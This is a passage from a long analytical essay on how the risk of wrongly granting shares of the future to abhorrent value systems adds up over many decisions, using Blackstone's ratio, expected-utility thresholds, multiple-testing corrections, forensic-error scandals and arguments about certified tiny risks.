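# How errors add up when many value systems are judged for a share of the long-term future

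## The question, and the criminal trial as a model for it

Philosophers who write about the long-term future often picture a civilisation that can settle other stars and galaxies. Its members would disagree about what to do with the space. Some would want lives much like the best lives of today, with less illness and more time. Others would want to fill it with as many happy minds as it can hold, or to leave most of it untouched. One group might seize everything, or the groups might agree to divide the resources, each using its share for its own ends. Dividing the resources raises the question of which groups should get a share, because some ends may be so harmful that nobody should receive the means to pursue them.

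A *claimant* is a person, group or other agent that asks for a share and whose value system the civilisation must judge. An *abhorrent* claimant is one that would use its share to do grave harm, for instance by creating minds in order to torment them. Every other claimant is *acceptable*, even if its plans seem odd or pointless to others. These definitions depend on what a claimant would actually do with its share, so its creed alone does not settle whether it is abhorrent. The *allocator* is the body that decides, based on evidence, who gets a share. It can make two kinds of error. *Wrongful inclusion* gives a share to an abhorrent claimant, and *wrongful exclusion* refuses a share to an acceptable one. The allocator's policy is defined by its *inclusion threshold*, the highest probability of being abhorrent at which it still includes a claimant.

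### Moral trade

Agreement looks attractive because groups with different values often want different things. Philosophers call an exchange *moral trade* when people make it to improve the world by their own standards. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives an example. Suppose that most people hold fairly common-sense ethical views, while a smaller group are total utilitarians, who judge a future by the sum of well-being in it. The majority turns the Milky Way into a common-sense utopia, and the utilitarians take all the other galaxies within reach for their own utopia. Each side ends up very close to the best future it could have had, because the majority gets nearly everything it values from one galaxy, while the utilitarians value each further galaxy about as much as the last.

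Such bargains do not always exist. Forethought expects little gain from trade between two groups that both want as much as they can get for different and very particular purposes. Where bargains are possible, there could be very many, because Forethought expects that superintelligent AI delegates will search for deals and that contracts will be unbreakable, with the whole process using few resources compared with the gains. There could then be a very large number of claimants and of decisions about them.

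Requiring both sides to approve a bargain protects only those two sides. If one claimant's idea of a good galaxy includes beings that suffer, those beings have no part in the bargain and may exist only because of it. That is a reason to have an allocator, even apart from the danger that one group will use threats to extort concessions from another. But if the allocator works by majority rule, the majority could ban goods that it values little and a minority values highly, as Forethought points out. Such a ban could easily be a wrongful exclusion.

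### Blackstone's ratio

A criminal court also acts on uncertain evidence and can err in two directions. William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries* date from the 1760s, thought it "better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer", and lawyers still call ten to one the Blackstone ratio. Others have given different numbers. *n Guilty Men* (Volokh 1997), a half-comic history of the maxim, traces a ratio of five to the seventeenth-century jurist Matthew Hale, twenty to the fifteenth-century chief justice John Fortescue, a hundred to Benjamin Franklin and a thousand to the medieval legal theorist Moses Maimonides.

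The usual way to turn such a proverb into a rule is expected utility theory. One multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates this with a case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991. Jill, a physician, has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. If a cure scores 100, relief 90 and death −100, drugs B and C each come out at zero (half of 100 plus half of −100) and drug A at 90. Jill should therefore prescribe drug A, even though she knows that either B or C would work better.

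The legal scholar John Kaplan applied the same reasoning to verdicts in 1968, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13 Kaplan, “Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process”*, lecture notes on his article, gives his rule. Suppose *p* is the probability, on the evidence, that the defendant is guilty, and a false acquittal counts as a loss of 1 and a false conviction as a loss of 10. Conviction then has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), and acquittal has an expected loss of *p*. Conviction has the lower expected loss when *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), that is, when *p* exceeds 10/11, or about 91%.

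If a wrongful conviction does *R* times as much harm as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for conviction is a probability of guilt of *R*/(*R* + 1). A ratio of nine gives 90%, the example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*. Equal harms give 50%, which fits most civil suits, and Maimonides' ratio of a thousand gives 99.9%. The harm of a wrong verdict is how much worse it is than the right verdict in the same case: what an innocent defendant loses by being convicted, or what society loses when a guilty one goes free.

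How much worse a false conviction is than a false acquittal is a value judgement. The philosopher Laudan wrote in *Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* that virtually everyone considers a false conviction worse. But in surveys of more than 12,000 people, *Error Aversions and Due Process* found that a majority of Americans rated the two errors as equally bad, which would put the threshold for conviction at 50%.

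### From verdicts to shares

The formula carries over to the allocator with little change. Let *q* be the probability that a claimant is abhorrent. Write *B* for the benefit of including an acceptable claimant rather than refusing it, and *L* for the loss from including an abhorrent claimant rather than refusing it. Refusal counts as zero. Inclusion is then worth (1 − *q*) × *B* − *q* × *L* on average, and it beats refusal when

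*q* < *B*/(*B* + *L*).

If *L* is a thousand times *B*, the inclusion threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. A claimant that is 99% likely to be acceptable has a 1% chance of being unacceptable, which is about ten times the threshold. Including it would be worth 0.99*B* − 10*B*, an expected loss of about nine times what an acceptable claimant brings. The allocator should refuse, though the refusal is almost certainly a mistake, just as Jill should pass over a drug that she knows would have been better. Once *L* is much larger than *B*, the threshold is close to *B*/*L*, so a tenfold increase in *L* cuts the threshold to about a tenth.

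There are reasons to expect a lopsided ratio. Forethought, writing about threats, notes that many moral views weigh bads more heavily than goods, and that some bads may take far fewer resources to create than any goods that would make up for them. But a very large *L* also exposes the formula to a standard complaint about expected utility theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that tiny probabilities of astronomically good or bad outcomes can get implausibly large weight. If *L* is large enough, the threshold shrinks to almost nothing even for a single claimant.

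A court gives the accused the benefit of the doubt because it fears wrongful punishment, whereas the allocator fears wrongful inclusion and so counts doubt against the claimant. As a proverb, its rule would be that it is better for a thousand acceptable claimants to go without than for one abhorrent claimant to get a share. Volokh found uncomfortable precedents for this form of the maxim. Otto von Bismarck reputedly preferred the suffering of ten innocent men to the escape of one guilty man, and Feliks Dzerzhinsky, who founded the Soviet secret police, preferred executing ten innocent men to letting one guilty man escape.

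Hiring is a milder comparison than a criminal trial. The MIT OpenCourseWare notes give the example of a school considering a possible child molester for a teaching job. Few parents would want the school to wait for proof before rejecting him, and losing a job offer is not a criminal punishment. Whether being refused a share of space is more like losing a job or being punished depends on what the claimant has left. A group that keeps its own solar system but is refused a galaxy can still live by its values. If a group gets nothing at all, the refusal is closer to a criminal punishment, and Blackstone's worry about punishing the innocent applies more strongly.

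### A ratio of costs is not a ratio of errors

According to *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996), a 91% threshold for conviction need not produce ten false acquittals for every false conviction, although many readers infer that it will because they take Blackstone's ten to one as a statement about frequencies. If a court tries a thousand defendants, each with a 95% probability of guilt, the 91% rule tells it to convict them all. It should then expect about fifty false convictions and no false acquittals. If another court follows the same rule with a thousand defendants who each have an 80% probability of guilt, it acquits them all, and should expect to free about 800 guilty people and convict no innocent ones.

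The ratio of errors depends on how well juries tell the innocent from the guilty and on what proportion of defendants are guilty. It can take any value, including ones where false convictions outnumber false acquittals. The threshold limits the counts only a little. If a court's probabilities are accurate, a 90% threshold means it should expect at most a tenth of its convictions to be mistaken, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A stricter threshold always reduces false convictions and increases false acquittals. Beyond that, the counts have to be measured, and Bushway (2011) set out to estimate them for murder cases and for hiring in *Estimating Empirical Blackstone Ratios in Two Settings*. As *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice* observes, nobody wants courts to ensure that exactly ten guilty defendants go free for each innocent one they convict.

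The same holds for shares of space. An allocator that sets *L* at a thousand times *B* is judging how bad one error is compared with the other. It is not predicting a thousand wrongful exclusions for each wrongful inclusion, and it has no reason to aim for that ratio.

### How common abhorrent claimants are

A similar confusion can arise when people ask how good a screening method is. The *false-pass rate* is the chance that an abhorrent claimant passes the screening, while the *per-decision error rate* is the chance that a given inclusion is wrongful. Only the per-decision error rate can be compared with the inclusion threshold, and calculating it from the false-pass rate requires knowing how common abhorrent claimants are.

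If 1% of a million claimants are abhorrent, a screen that passes 1% of the abhorrent and 90% of the rest will include 100 of the 10,000 abhorrent claimants and 891,000 of the 990,000 acceptable ones. About 0.011% of the included claimants, or one in nine thousand, are then abhorrent. This share is about ninety times smaller than the 1% false-pass rate because few of the claimants were abhorrent to begin with.

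If abhorrent claimants are more common, the same screen gives very different results:

| Abhorrent share of a million claimants | Wrongful inclusions | Wrongful exclusions | Per-decision error rate | Wrongful exclusions per wrongful inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 99,000 | 0.011% | 990 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 90,000 | 0.12% | 90 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.1% | 10 |

The bottom row matches Blackstone's ten to one only by accident, since nobody weighed the harm of either error. The column of per-decision error rates matters more. The screen meets a threshold of 0.1% when 1% of claimants are abhorrent and narrowly misses it when 10% are. If more than about 8% are abhorrent, an allocator with *L* at a thousand times *B* and no other evidence should refuse even the claimants that pass, and so refuse everyone until it has a better screen. One strict threshold and a pessimistic guess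 about who is applying can therefore lead to near-universal exclusion.

Research on criminal trials offers little help with such guesses. A false acquittal, in which a guilty defendant goes free, is the closest legal counterpart of an abhorrent claimant passing the screen. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) counted more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions but virtually no well-designed study of how often false acquittals happen. He found hardly any evidence for the belief that false acquittals outnumber false convictions by ten to one.

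### Why a court can carry on

Courts continue to operate even though they know they convict some innocent people. This is bearable largely because of three features of the errors. They are spread over many trials, so a legislature can judge its rules by the total errors they produce. The harm from each error is limited, since even the worst false conviction destroys one life and damages those around it. The errors are also roughly independent, because a mistaken witness in one trial does not mislead the jury in another.

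The limit on how much harm one error can do is the assumption that most clearly fails for the long-term future. An abhorrent claimant given a galaxy might cause more suffering than any number of good inclusions could offset. It is also doubtful that errors would be independent, because one flaw in a screening method could let in many abhorrent claimants. There may still be many decisions, but that helps a court only because no single mistake far outweighs all the others.

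Lawyers have long treated the standard of proof as a policy for a whole series of trials. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), which *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* quotes, the US Supreme Court tied such standards to the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". The leading modern defence of Blackstone's principle compares the costs of errors in individual cases, and *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) objects that this leaves out the principle's effects on the justice system as a whole. The article says the size of those effects is uncertain, but they could even leave innocent defendants worse off. An allocator should expect system-wide effects too, if only because abhorrent claimants that know the threshold will study how to meet it.

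The formula *B*/(*B* + *L*) has no term for the number of decisions, so the thousandth claimant faces the same threshold as the first. But a civilisation that dreads even one wrongful inclusion has reason to care about *total risk*, the chance that at least one inclusion in the series is wrongful. A further inclusion can never lower that chance. In a passage that Volokh reprints, Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that writers had raised Blackstone's number from ten to a hundred to a thousand, until some demanded absolute certainty, on which principle "nobody ought to be punished, lest an innocent man be punished". By the same reasoning, an allocator could end up giving nobody a share, lest an abhorrent claimant get one. Must the inclusion threshold tighten as the decisions multiply, and if so, does it stop short of excluding everyone?

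## How small chances of error add up

Suppose an allocator includes *N* claimants, and each inclusion has the same small chance *e* of being wrongful. Suppose also that the errors are independent, so that a mistake about one claimant makes a mistake about another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all *N* inclusions are right is then (1 − *e*)ᴺ. Total risk is the remainder:

1 − (1 − *e*)ᴺ.

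The chance of at least one wrongful inclusion in a series of *N*, each with error rate *e*, is close to *Ne* as long as *Ne* is small. With an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 0.996% for ten inclusions and 9.5% for a hundred, while *Ne* gives 1% and 10%. The approximation fails for longer series because no probability can exceed 100%. The actual chance passes 50% at the 693rd inclusion and reaches 63% after 1,000 and 99.995% after 10,000.

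An allocator that includes 10,000 claimants at the edge of the 0.1% threshold worked out earlier should expect about ten wrongful inclusions. An allocator that wants to keep total risk under some limit *d* cannot accept this. It needs *Ne* to be no more than *d*, so it can allow each inclusion an error rate of at most

*d*/*N*.

If the total chance of a wrongful inclusion is limited to 1% across 10,000 inclusions, each inclusion can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of error, which is a thousand times stricter than 0.1%. Refusals do not count towards *N*, because a refusal cannot be a wrongful inclusion. The allocator can therefore also meet the limit by including fewer claimants, but at an error rate of 0.1% it can include only ten.

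The ceiling of *d*/*N* holds whether or not the errors are independent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, because the sum counts any overlap between the events more than once. If each of *N* inclusions has an error rate of at most *d*/*N*, total risk is at most *N* × *d*/*N* = *d*. Statisticians call this the Bonferroni correction and use it to limit the risk of a false discovery when they test many hypotheses at once. Aharoni and Rosset (2013), in *Generalized Alpha Investing*, count it among the simplest methods, which assume nothing about the set-up and hold in every scenario. An allocator who knew that the errors were independent could raise the ceiling only slightly, by about half a percent of its value at a limit of 1%.

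### Series with no last decision

If the allocator does not know how many claimants will come, it cannot set error rates by dividing by *N*, but it can still give the first inclusion an error rate *e*₁, the second *e*₂ and so on. If the errors are independent and the series never ends, the chance of at least one error stays below 1 only if the error rates have a finite sum.

For any error rate *x*, 1 − *x* is never more than e^(−*x*), where e is the base of natural logarithms. The chance that every inclusion so far is right is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the error rates. If that sum grows without limit, this chance shrinks to zero. If the sum is finite, the rates beyond some point in the series add up to less than one half, so the chance of an error after that point is also less than one half. Only finitely many inclusions come before that point, so there is some chance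 that all of them are right, unless one of them was certain to be wrong.

Three ways of setting the error rates give very different results. In all three, the first inclusion has an error rate of 0.1%. The first way keeps that rate for every later inclusion. The second gives the *i*-th inclusion a rate of 0.001/*i*, so the tenth has a rate of 0.01%. The third gives it a rate of 0.001/*i*², so the tenth has a rate of 0.001%.

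| Number of inclusions | Total risk, constant 0.001 | Total risk, 0.001/*i* | Total risk, 0.001/*i*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.75% | 0.16% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| 10²² | almost 100% | 5.0% | 0.16% |
| endless | 100% | 100% | 0.16% |

The sum of 1/*i*² over all positive whole numbers is π²/6, or about 1.645, so the third column never passes 0.17%. The sum of 1/*i* has no finite limit, but it grows only logarithmically, and total risk in the second column does not reach one half until after more than 10³⁰⁰ inclusions. The difference between a finite and an infinite sum is therefore decisive only for a series that never ends, and a long but finite series could use either of the falling schedules and keep total risk within a modest limit.

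The falling schedules make the test harder for later claimants. The permitted error rate is one in a thousand for the first claimant, but for the millionth it is one in a billion under the second schedule and one in 10¹⁵ under the third. Aharoni and Rosset describe the same guarantee for a possibly infinite stream of statistical tests. They show that if the permitted error rates add up to no more than the budget, the chance of any false discovery stays within the budget. Statisticians have studied extensively how best to divide such a budget.

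The same arithmetic applies to a civilisation's survival under a recurring risk of extinction. If the risk is a constant 0.1% per century, the civilisation has an even chance of lasting about 693 centuries and no chance of lasting for ever. *Survival Strategies* (2008), a mathematical essay, concludes that indefinite survival requires the chance of getting through each further period to rise fast enough, and that this is feasible for a civilisation with many independent copies, as long as the survival of any one copy counts as success. Additional independent copies lower the chance of losing them all, but additional independent inclusions raise the allocator's total risk, because one failure breaks its limit.

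*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) points out that stagnation is not safe once a risky technology exists, and that further technical development may lower cumulative risk by bringing protective technologies sooner or by making people rich enough to pay for safety. Similarly, if an allocator keeps including claimants at a constant error rate, its total risk rises even though no decision is worse than the one before.

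### What counts as one decision

The ceiling and the schedules both depend on the number of decisions, and there are several ways to count them. The allocator could judge each value system once and admit everyone who holds an approved one. It could judge each group of people separately, since two groups with the same values may behave differently. It could also make a new decision for every galaxy it hands out, or review each share at regular intervals.

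Physics limits how many galaxies can be reached. Space is expanding, and distant galaxies are receding so fast that a signal sent today will never reach them. *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), by the philosopher Toby Ord, calls the region a signal could still reach the "affectable universe". Ord puts its radius at 16.5 billion light years and calculates that it contains about 17.5 billion galaxies, which he rounds to 20 billion because astronomers are unsure how common galaxies are. The region's boundary is at a redshift of about 1.8, where redshift measures how far expansion has stretched a galaxy's light. *The Expanding Universe* (2025), an encyclopedia chapter, gives the same redshift. About three galaxies move out of reach each year.

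These numbers are the most that could be settled. Spacecraft limited to a tenth of the speed of light could reach only about a thousandth as much matter, or some 20 million galaxies. The estimates also assume the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model and that the limits might not hold if it is wrong.

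If total risk is limited to 1%, the maximum risk allowed per unit depends greatly on which unit is chosen. The numbers of value systems and groups below, and the interval between reviews, are made up for illustration.

| One decision for each | Number of decisions | Highest error rate per decision |
|---|---|---|
| value system | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| group | 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| galaxy | 20 billion | 1 in 2 trillion |
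| galaxy, reviewed every million years for 150 billion years | 3 × 10¹⁵ | 1 in 3 × 10¹⁷ |

The last row stops at 150 billion years because Ord estimates that by then our Local Group of 55 galaxies will have lost all contact with the rest of the universe, and other groups will be isolated at about the same time. A single central body could not carry out most of these reviews. Even at the speed of light, a traveller could reach a galaxy and then return or send back a report only within the nearer half of the radius, which holds around 2 billion of the 20 billion galaxies. Reviews further out would have to be local, and local reviewers might come to hold different values from the body that appointed them.

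An allocator can change *N* by merging or splitting decisions, even though the claimants stay the same. Suppose a claimant with a 0.1% chance of being abhorrent asks for a thousand galaxies. This claimant adds a risk of 0.1% whether the allocator records one decision or a thousand, because if the claimant is abhorrent, all thousand grants are wrongful. An allocator that counted a thousand decisions and applied *d*/*N* would stay within its limit, but would hold the claimant to a standard a thousand times stricter than the limit requires.

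Claimants have an incentive to merge. Suppose ten groups, each with an independent 0.1% chance of being abhorrent, form a coalition and submit one application. The allocator now makes a tenth as many decisions, so it can accept ten times the chance of error in each. But the chance that the coalition contains at least one abhorrent group is about 1%, also ten times higher. The coalition therefore gains nothing if the allocator judges it by its worst member. If the allocator looks only at the coalition's shared manifesto, an abhorrent group can get in alongside nine acceptable ones and benefit from the looser standard.

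Reviews divide one permanent decision into a series of decisions about shorter periods. Ord warns that over billions of years a civilisation's values could drift so far that something very different replaces it. An allocator that grants a share for ever must therefore consider everything the claimant's successors might do with it. If it grants the share for a million years at a time, each decision needs to be right only about that period. If the allocator learns nothing between reviews, the chances of error for the separate periods add up to the same total as before. Reviews reduce the risk only if they catch a change in values while the allocator can still take the share back. They increase the number of decisions, but without them any drift would continue unnoticed.

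### Errors with a common cause

The thousand grants to one claimant are an extreme case of dependent errors, since either all of them are right or all of them are wrong. Errors about different claimants can also be linked. If the allocator uses one test to judge 10,000 claimants and the test consistently misses a certain kind of problem, the allocator may make the same mistake thousands of times.

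If 10,000 inclusions have an average error rate of 0.1%, the expected number of wrongful inclusions is ten, no matter how the errors are related, because expected numbers add. If the errors are independent, the actual number will usually be between four and sixteen, and the chance of at least one is 99.995%. If the errors are fully shared, there is a 0.1% chance that all 10,000 inclusions are wrongful and a 99.9% chance that none is. In an intermediate case, the allocator uses a hundred separate tests, each for a batch of a hundred claimants, and errors are fully shared within each batch. The chance of at least one wrongful inclusion is then 9.5%, and when one occurs there are at least a hundred.

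The total risk of making at least one error can therefore lie anywhere from the largest single error rate to the sum of all the rates, or to 100% if the sum is larger than that. An allocator that cares only about this total will prefer errors that happen together, so it will want to use one test for everybody. That is an odd preference, because it brings a small chance of getting everything wrong at once. Whether the trade is a good one depends on what kind of loss the allocator is trying to avoid.

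Errors in criminal trials are less independent than they may seem, because many trials rely on the same experts. For decades FBI examiners testified about whether hairs from crime scenes resembled those of defendants. By March 2015 an official review had covered about 500 cases, including 268 in which an examiner's trial testimony pointed to the defendant's guilt. The US defence lawyers' association (NACDL), which assisted the review, reports in its *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project* that juries heard erroneous statements in 257 of those 268 trials (about 96%). The errors affected 33 of the 35 cases that ended in a death sentence. By the association's count, 26 of 27 examiners had given erroneous testimony or written erroneous reports, though some press accounts put the total number of examiners at 28.

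It is very unlikely that so many examiners went wrong independently. The FBI acknowledged that its hair examiners had no written standards until 2012 for explaining their results in court, the Los Angeles Times (2015) reported. The bureau had also trained hundreds of state and local analysts in the same techniques, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *FBI Acknowledges Flawed Forensic Testimony Affected at Least 32 Death Penalty Cases*, so the mistakes probably reached trials outside the review. However, the 96% is a rate of erroneous testimony, and the rate of wrongful convictions can't be inferred from it because there may have been other evidence of guilt, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *FBI admits to flawed forensic testimony* cautions.

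One person can do similar damage. Annie Dookhan, a chemist who worked for nine years at a state drug laboratory outside Boston, admitted reporting positive results for evidence she had never tested and sometimes forging colleagues' signatures (Alabama Public Radio, 2017). Some 24,000 convictions of about 20,000 people had depended at least partly on her tests (Associated Press, 2017). In April 2017 the state's highest court announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases from seven counties (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, *Supreme Judicial Court Dismisses Over 21,000 Cases*, 2017). The dismissals show that the courts could no longer rely on the evidence against the defendants, but not how many of them were innocent.

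Suppose that, before the fraud came to light, someone had estimated a 1% chance that each of those 24,000 convictions rested on an untrustworthy test. The expected number of such convictions would have been 240. If the errors were independent, the actual number would almost certainly have fallen between 190 and 290. But if 1% was the chance that the chemist was dishonest, the likely number was zero, with a 1% chance of losing all 24,000. An auditor who checked the average and assumed independence would have had no warning of what happened.

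A justice system can survive such a scandal because it has many laboratories, and most of its trials involve no forensic chemist. The allocator may have only one theory of which value systems are dangerous. Trouble can also spread from one share to another, a kind of dependence that courts mostly do not face. Ord expects that until the groups of galaxies lose contact, ideological problems or war in one place could spread to others and raise the risk of "correlated disaster" across a large region of space. After about 150 billion years, distance would prevent that.

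### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

An allocator cannot establish by trial and error that its error rate is one in a billion, because that would take billions of past cases in which it learned how the claimants turned out. It has to rely on an argument, such as a theory of how values form or a proof that the screening method works, so the estimated error rate can be trusted only if that argument is sound.

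Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what follows from this. When an expert calculates that a disaster has a probability of one in a billion, the figure is the probability of the disaster if the calculation and everything behind it are sound. The probability that matters has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed).

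Suppose an argument gives a risk of 10⁻⁹, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is. The possibility of a flaw adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10⁻⁵, to the total risk. The total is therefore about one in 100,000, which is ten thousand times the argument's figure. It would still be about 10⁻⁵ if the argument had given a risk of 10⁻²⁰. Ord and colleagues assume a lower risk of disaster if the argument is flawed, 1 in 1,000, and still get a total risk a thousand times the argument's figure.

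Both inputs are hard to estimate. Ord and colleagues base the chance of a flaw on how often journals retract papers. The raw rate in a large biomedical database was about 6 in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound on the rate of serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted, though they concede that the hard sciences may do better than biomedicine. A theory of which value systems will prove dangerous seems unlikely to be more reliable than a physics paper. The risk if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and the 1% above is only an assumption.

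Ord and colleagues' main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, but they also examine the safety case for the older Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that the Brookhaven collider might create a strange form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year of operation. The formula for total risk also applies to the steps of a single argument. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this one and calculated that even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument failed somewhere.

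The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but observers would find themselves on a surviving planet even if most planets were destroyed. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, so the mistake turned out to be harmless. It is still evidence that experts can miss a flaw in an argument when a great deal depends on it.

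Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about an argument could as easily lower a middling probability as raise it, but that it tends to raise a certified figure close to zero, because nearly every alternative is higher. They also apply their method to their own argument. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and certified figures should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% is enough to raise an estimate of 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻⁷ in their example.

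Ord and colleagues argue that the method would not forbid everything, even though nobody can prove that an act as trivial as dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a falling pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to bring disaster, and the two possibilities cancel. This argument is weaker when a claimant asks for a galaxy, because resources in the wrong hands can clearly do harm. The allocator cannot assume that the risks of including and refusing the claimant cancel, and has to compare them.

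As a remedy, Ord and colleagues recommend a second, independent argument. A later study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, uses two such arguments. Theory predicts that any such black holes would evaporate, and if the theory is wrong, the long lives of white dwarfs and neutron stars still show that black holes could not consume the Earth quickly. Even so, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites Mangano's talk of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ as an example of a number far smaller than the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong.

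An allocator's total risk depends heavily on whether all the inclusions rest on the same argument. Suppose one screening method certifies each of 10,000 inclusions at a 10⁻⁹ risk of being wrongful, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the method is flawed, in which case each inclusion has an independent 1% chance of being wrongful. The certified risk of at least one wrongful inclusion is 10⁻⁵. The actual risk is about 0.1%, because if the method is flawed, the allocator will almost certainly make some wrongful inclusions and should expect about a hundred. Treating the 10,000 inclusions as independent risks of 10⁻⁵ would give a total risk of 9.5%. The expected number of wrongful inclusions is 0.1 in both calculations, but with a shared flaw they rarely occur, and when they do, there are many at once.

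A shared flaw thus limits how high total risk can climb. In this example, total risk reaches 0.05% after 69 inclusions, and after a few hundred it hardly rises for a long while. An allocator with a limit of 1% could go on including claimants, but one with a limit of 0.01% would have to stop after ten. Lowering the certified risk for each claimant would not help, but adding a second, independent check would. If each check has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

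If every claimant instead needs a separate argument, with its own independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, each inclusion has an error rate of at least 10⁻⁵, whatever rate the allocator has chosen for it. The schedule of 0.001/*i*² falls to that level at the tenth inclusion, and the schedule of 0.001/*i* at the hundredth. After that, the actual error rate stays near 10⁻⁵ while the planned one keeps falling, so the sum of the actual rates no longer has a finite limit. The chance of at least one wrongful inclusion reaches one half after about 69,000 inclusions.

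## When the number of decisions changes the threshold

An allocator that includes enough claimants at a constant error rate will almost certainly include an abhorrent one. Whether it should therefore become stricter depends on how the losses from separate errors combine.

### Losses that add up

Loss is *additive* when the total is the sum of what each decision brings and no decision affects the others. Let *B* and *L* be the benefit and the loss defined earlier, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability that claimant *i* is abhorrent. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the allocator's expected total is the sum, over the claimants it includes, of

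(1 − *q*ᵢ) × *B* − *q*ᵢ × *L*.

Each term depends on only one claimant, so the allocator maximizes the expected total by including every claimant whose term is positive and refusing every claimant whose term is negative. A term is positive when *q*ᵢ < *B*/(*B* + *L*). This is the threshold for a single claimant, and it stays the same as the number of claimants grows.

Suppose *L* is a thousand times *B*, so that the threshold is about 0.1%, and a billion claimants each have a 0.05% chance of being abhorrent. Including one of them is worth about 0.5*B* on average, so including them all is worth about 500 million *B*. The allocator should expect to wrongly include half a million claimants and lose 500 million *B* as a result, but the acceptable claimants add nearly a billion *B*, and both totals grow in proportion to the number of claimants.

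For the same reason, courts do not raise the standard of proof as trials accumulate. If a country holds twice as many trials, it should expect twice as many false convictions and twice as many correct verdicts, so a standard that struck the right balance before still does. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, 2021) compares the rising chance of at least one false finding to the fact that people who make more decisions are more likely to make a mistake somewhere. Viviano and his coauthors grant that this is indisputable, but it does not settle whether the rule for each decision should change.

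*Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) makes the same distinction for scientists. A researcher who tests millions of hypotheses and draws a separate conclusion from each test needs no correction for the number of tests. A correction is necessary when the researcher makes a joint claim that a single false positive would make false. "This claimant is acceptable" is a separate conclusion, while "we have let in nobody abhorrent" is a joint claim.

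The proof holds even if errors are not independent, because expected values still add. It assumes that including one claimant changes neither the value of including another nor the evidence about that other claimant. If evidence about one claimant bears on a second, the allocator should use it to estimate the second claimant's *q*, then apply the same threshold. If the allocator can watch how early claimants behave before deciding on later ones, including an early claimant also has some value as an experiment, which could justify accepting one slightly over the threshold.

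If losses add, it also doesn't matter what the allocator counts as one decision. Thoma (2019) points out in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* that if gambles are independent in both probability and utility, an expected utility maximiser can divide them into decisions however she likes without changing her choices. The allocator would therefore reach the same verdicts whether the decisions were counted by value system, group or galaxy.

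### One disaster that ruins everything

Now suppose that a single abhorrent claimant would ruin everything, for example by starting a war that destroys all the other shares. The allocator would lose the gains from its other inclusions and suffer a further loss *D*. A second abhorrent claimant would add no further loss, because the first would already have ruined everything.

Let *S* be the gains from the claimants already included, provided all of them are acceptable. If the allocator stops there, it keeps *S*. If it includes one more claimant, it ends up with *S* + *B* if that claimant is acceptable and with −*D* if not. Including the claimant is worthwhile if

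(1 − *q*) × (*S* + *B*) − *q* × *D* ≥ *S*,

which rearranges to

*q* ≤ *B*/(*B* + *S* + *D*).

This formula omits the chance that an earlier inclusion was wrongful. If one was, disaster will follow whatever the allocator does next, so it can decide as though all the earlier inclusions were right.

The formula is the ordinary threshold *B*/(*B* + *L*) with *S* + *D* in place of *L*. Each success adds to *S*, so there is more to lose and the threshold falls. If *D* is zero, the first claimant faces a threshold of 100%, because there is nothing to lose yet. The second faces 50% and the thousandth 0.1%.

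If all claimants have the same probability *p* of being abhorrent, the allocator should go on until the threshold falls below *p*. The best number to include is then about

1/*p* − *D*/*B*.

The results for *p* = 0.1% are:

| Further loss *D* | Best number to include | Total risk at that number | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 63% | 368*B* |
| 400*B* | 600 | 45% | 149*B* |
| 900*B* | 100 | 9.5% | 4.8*B* |
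| 1,000*B* or more | none | 0% | 0 |

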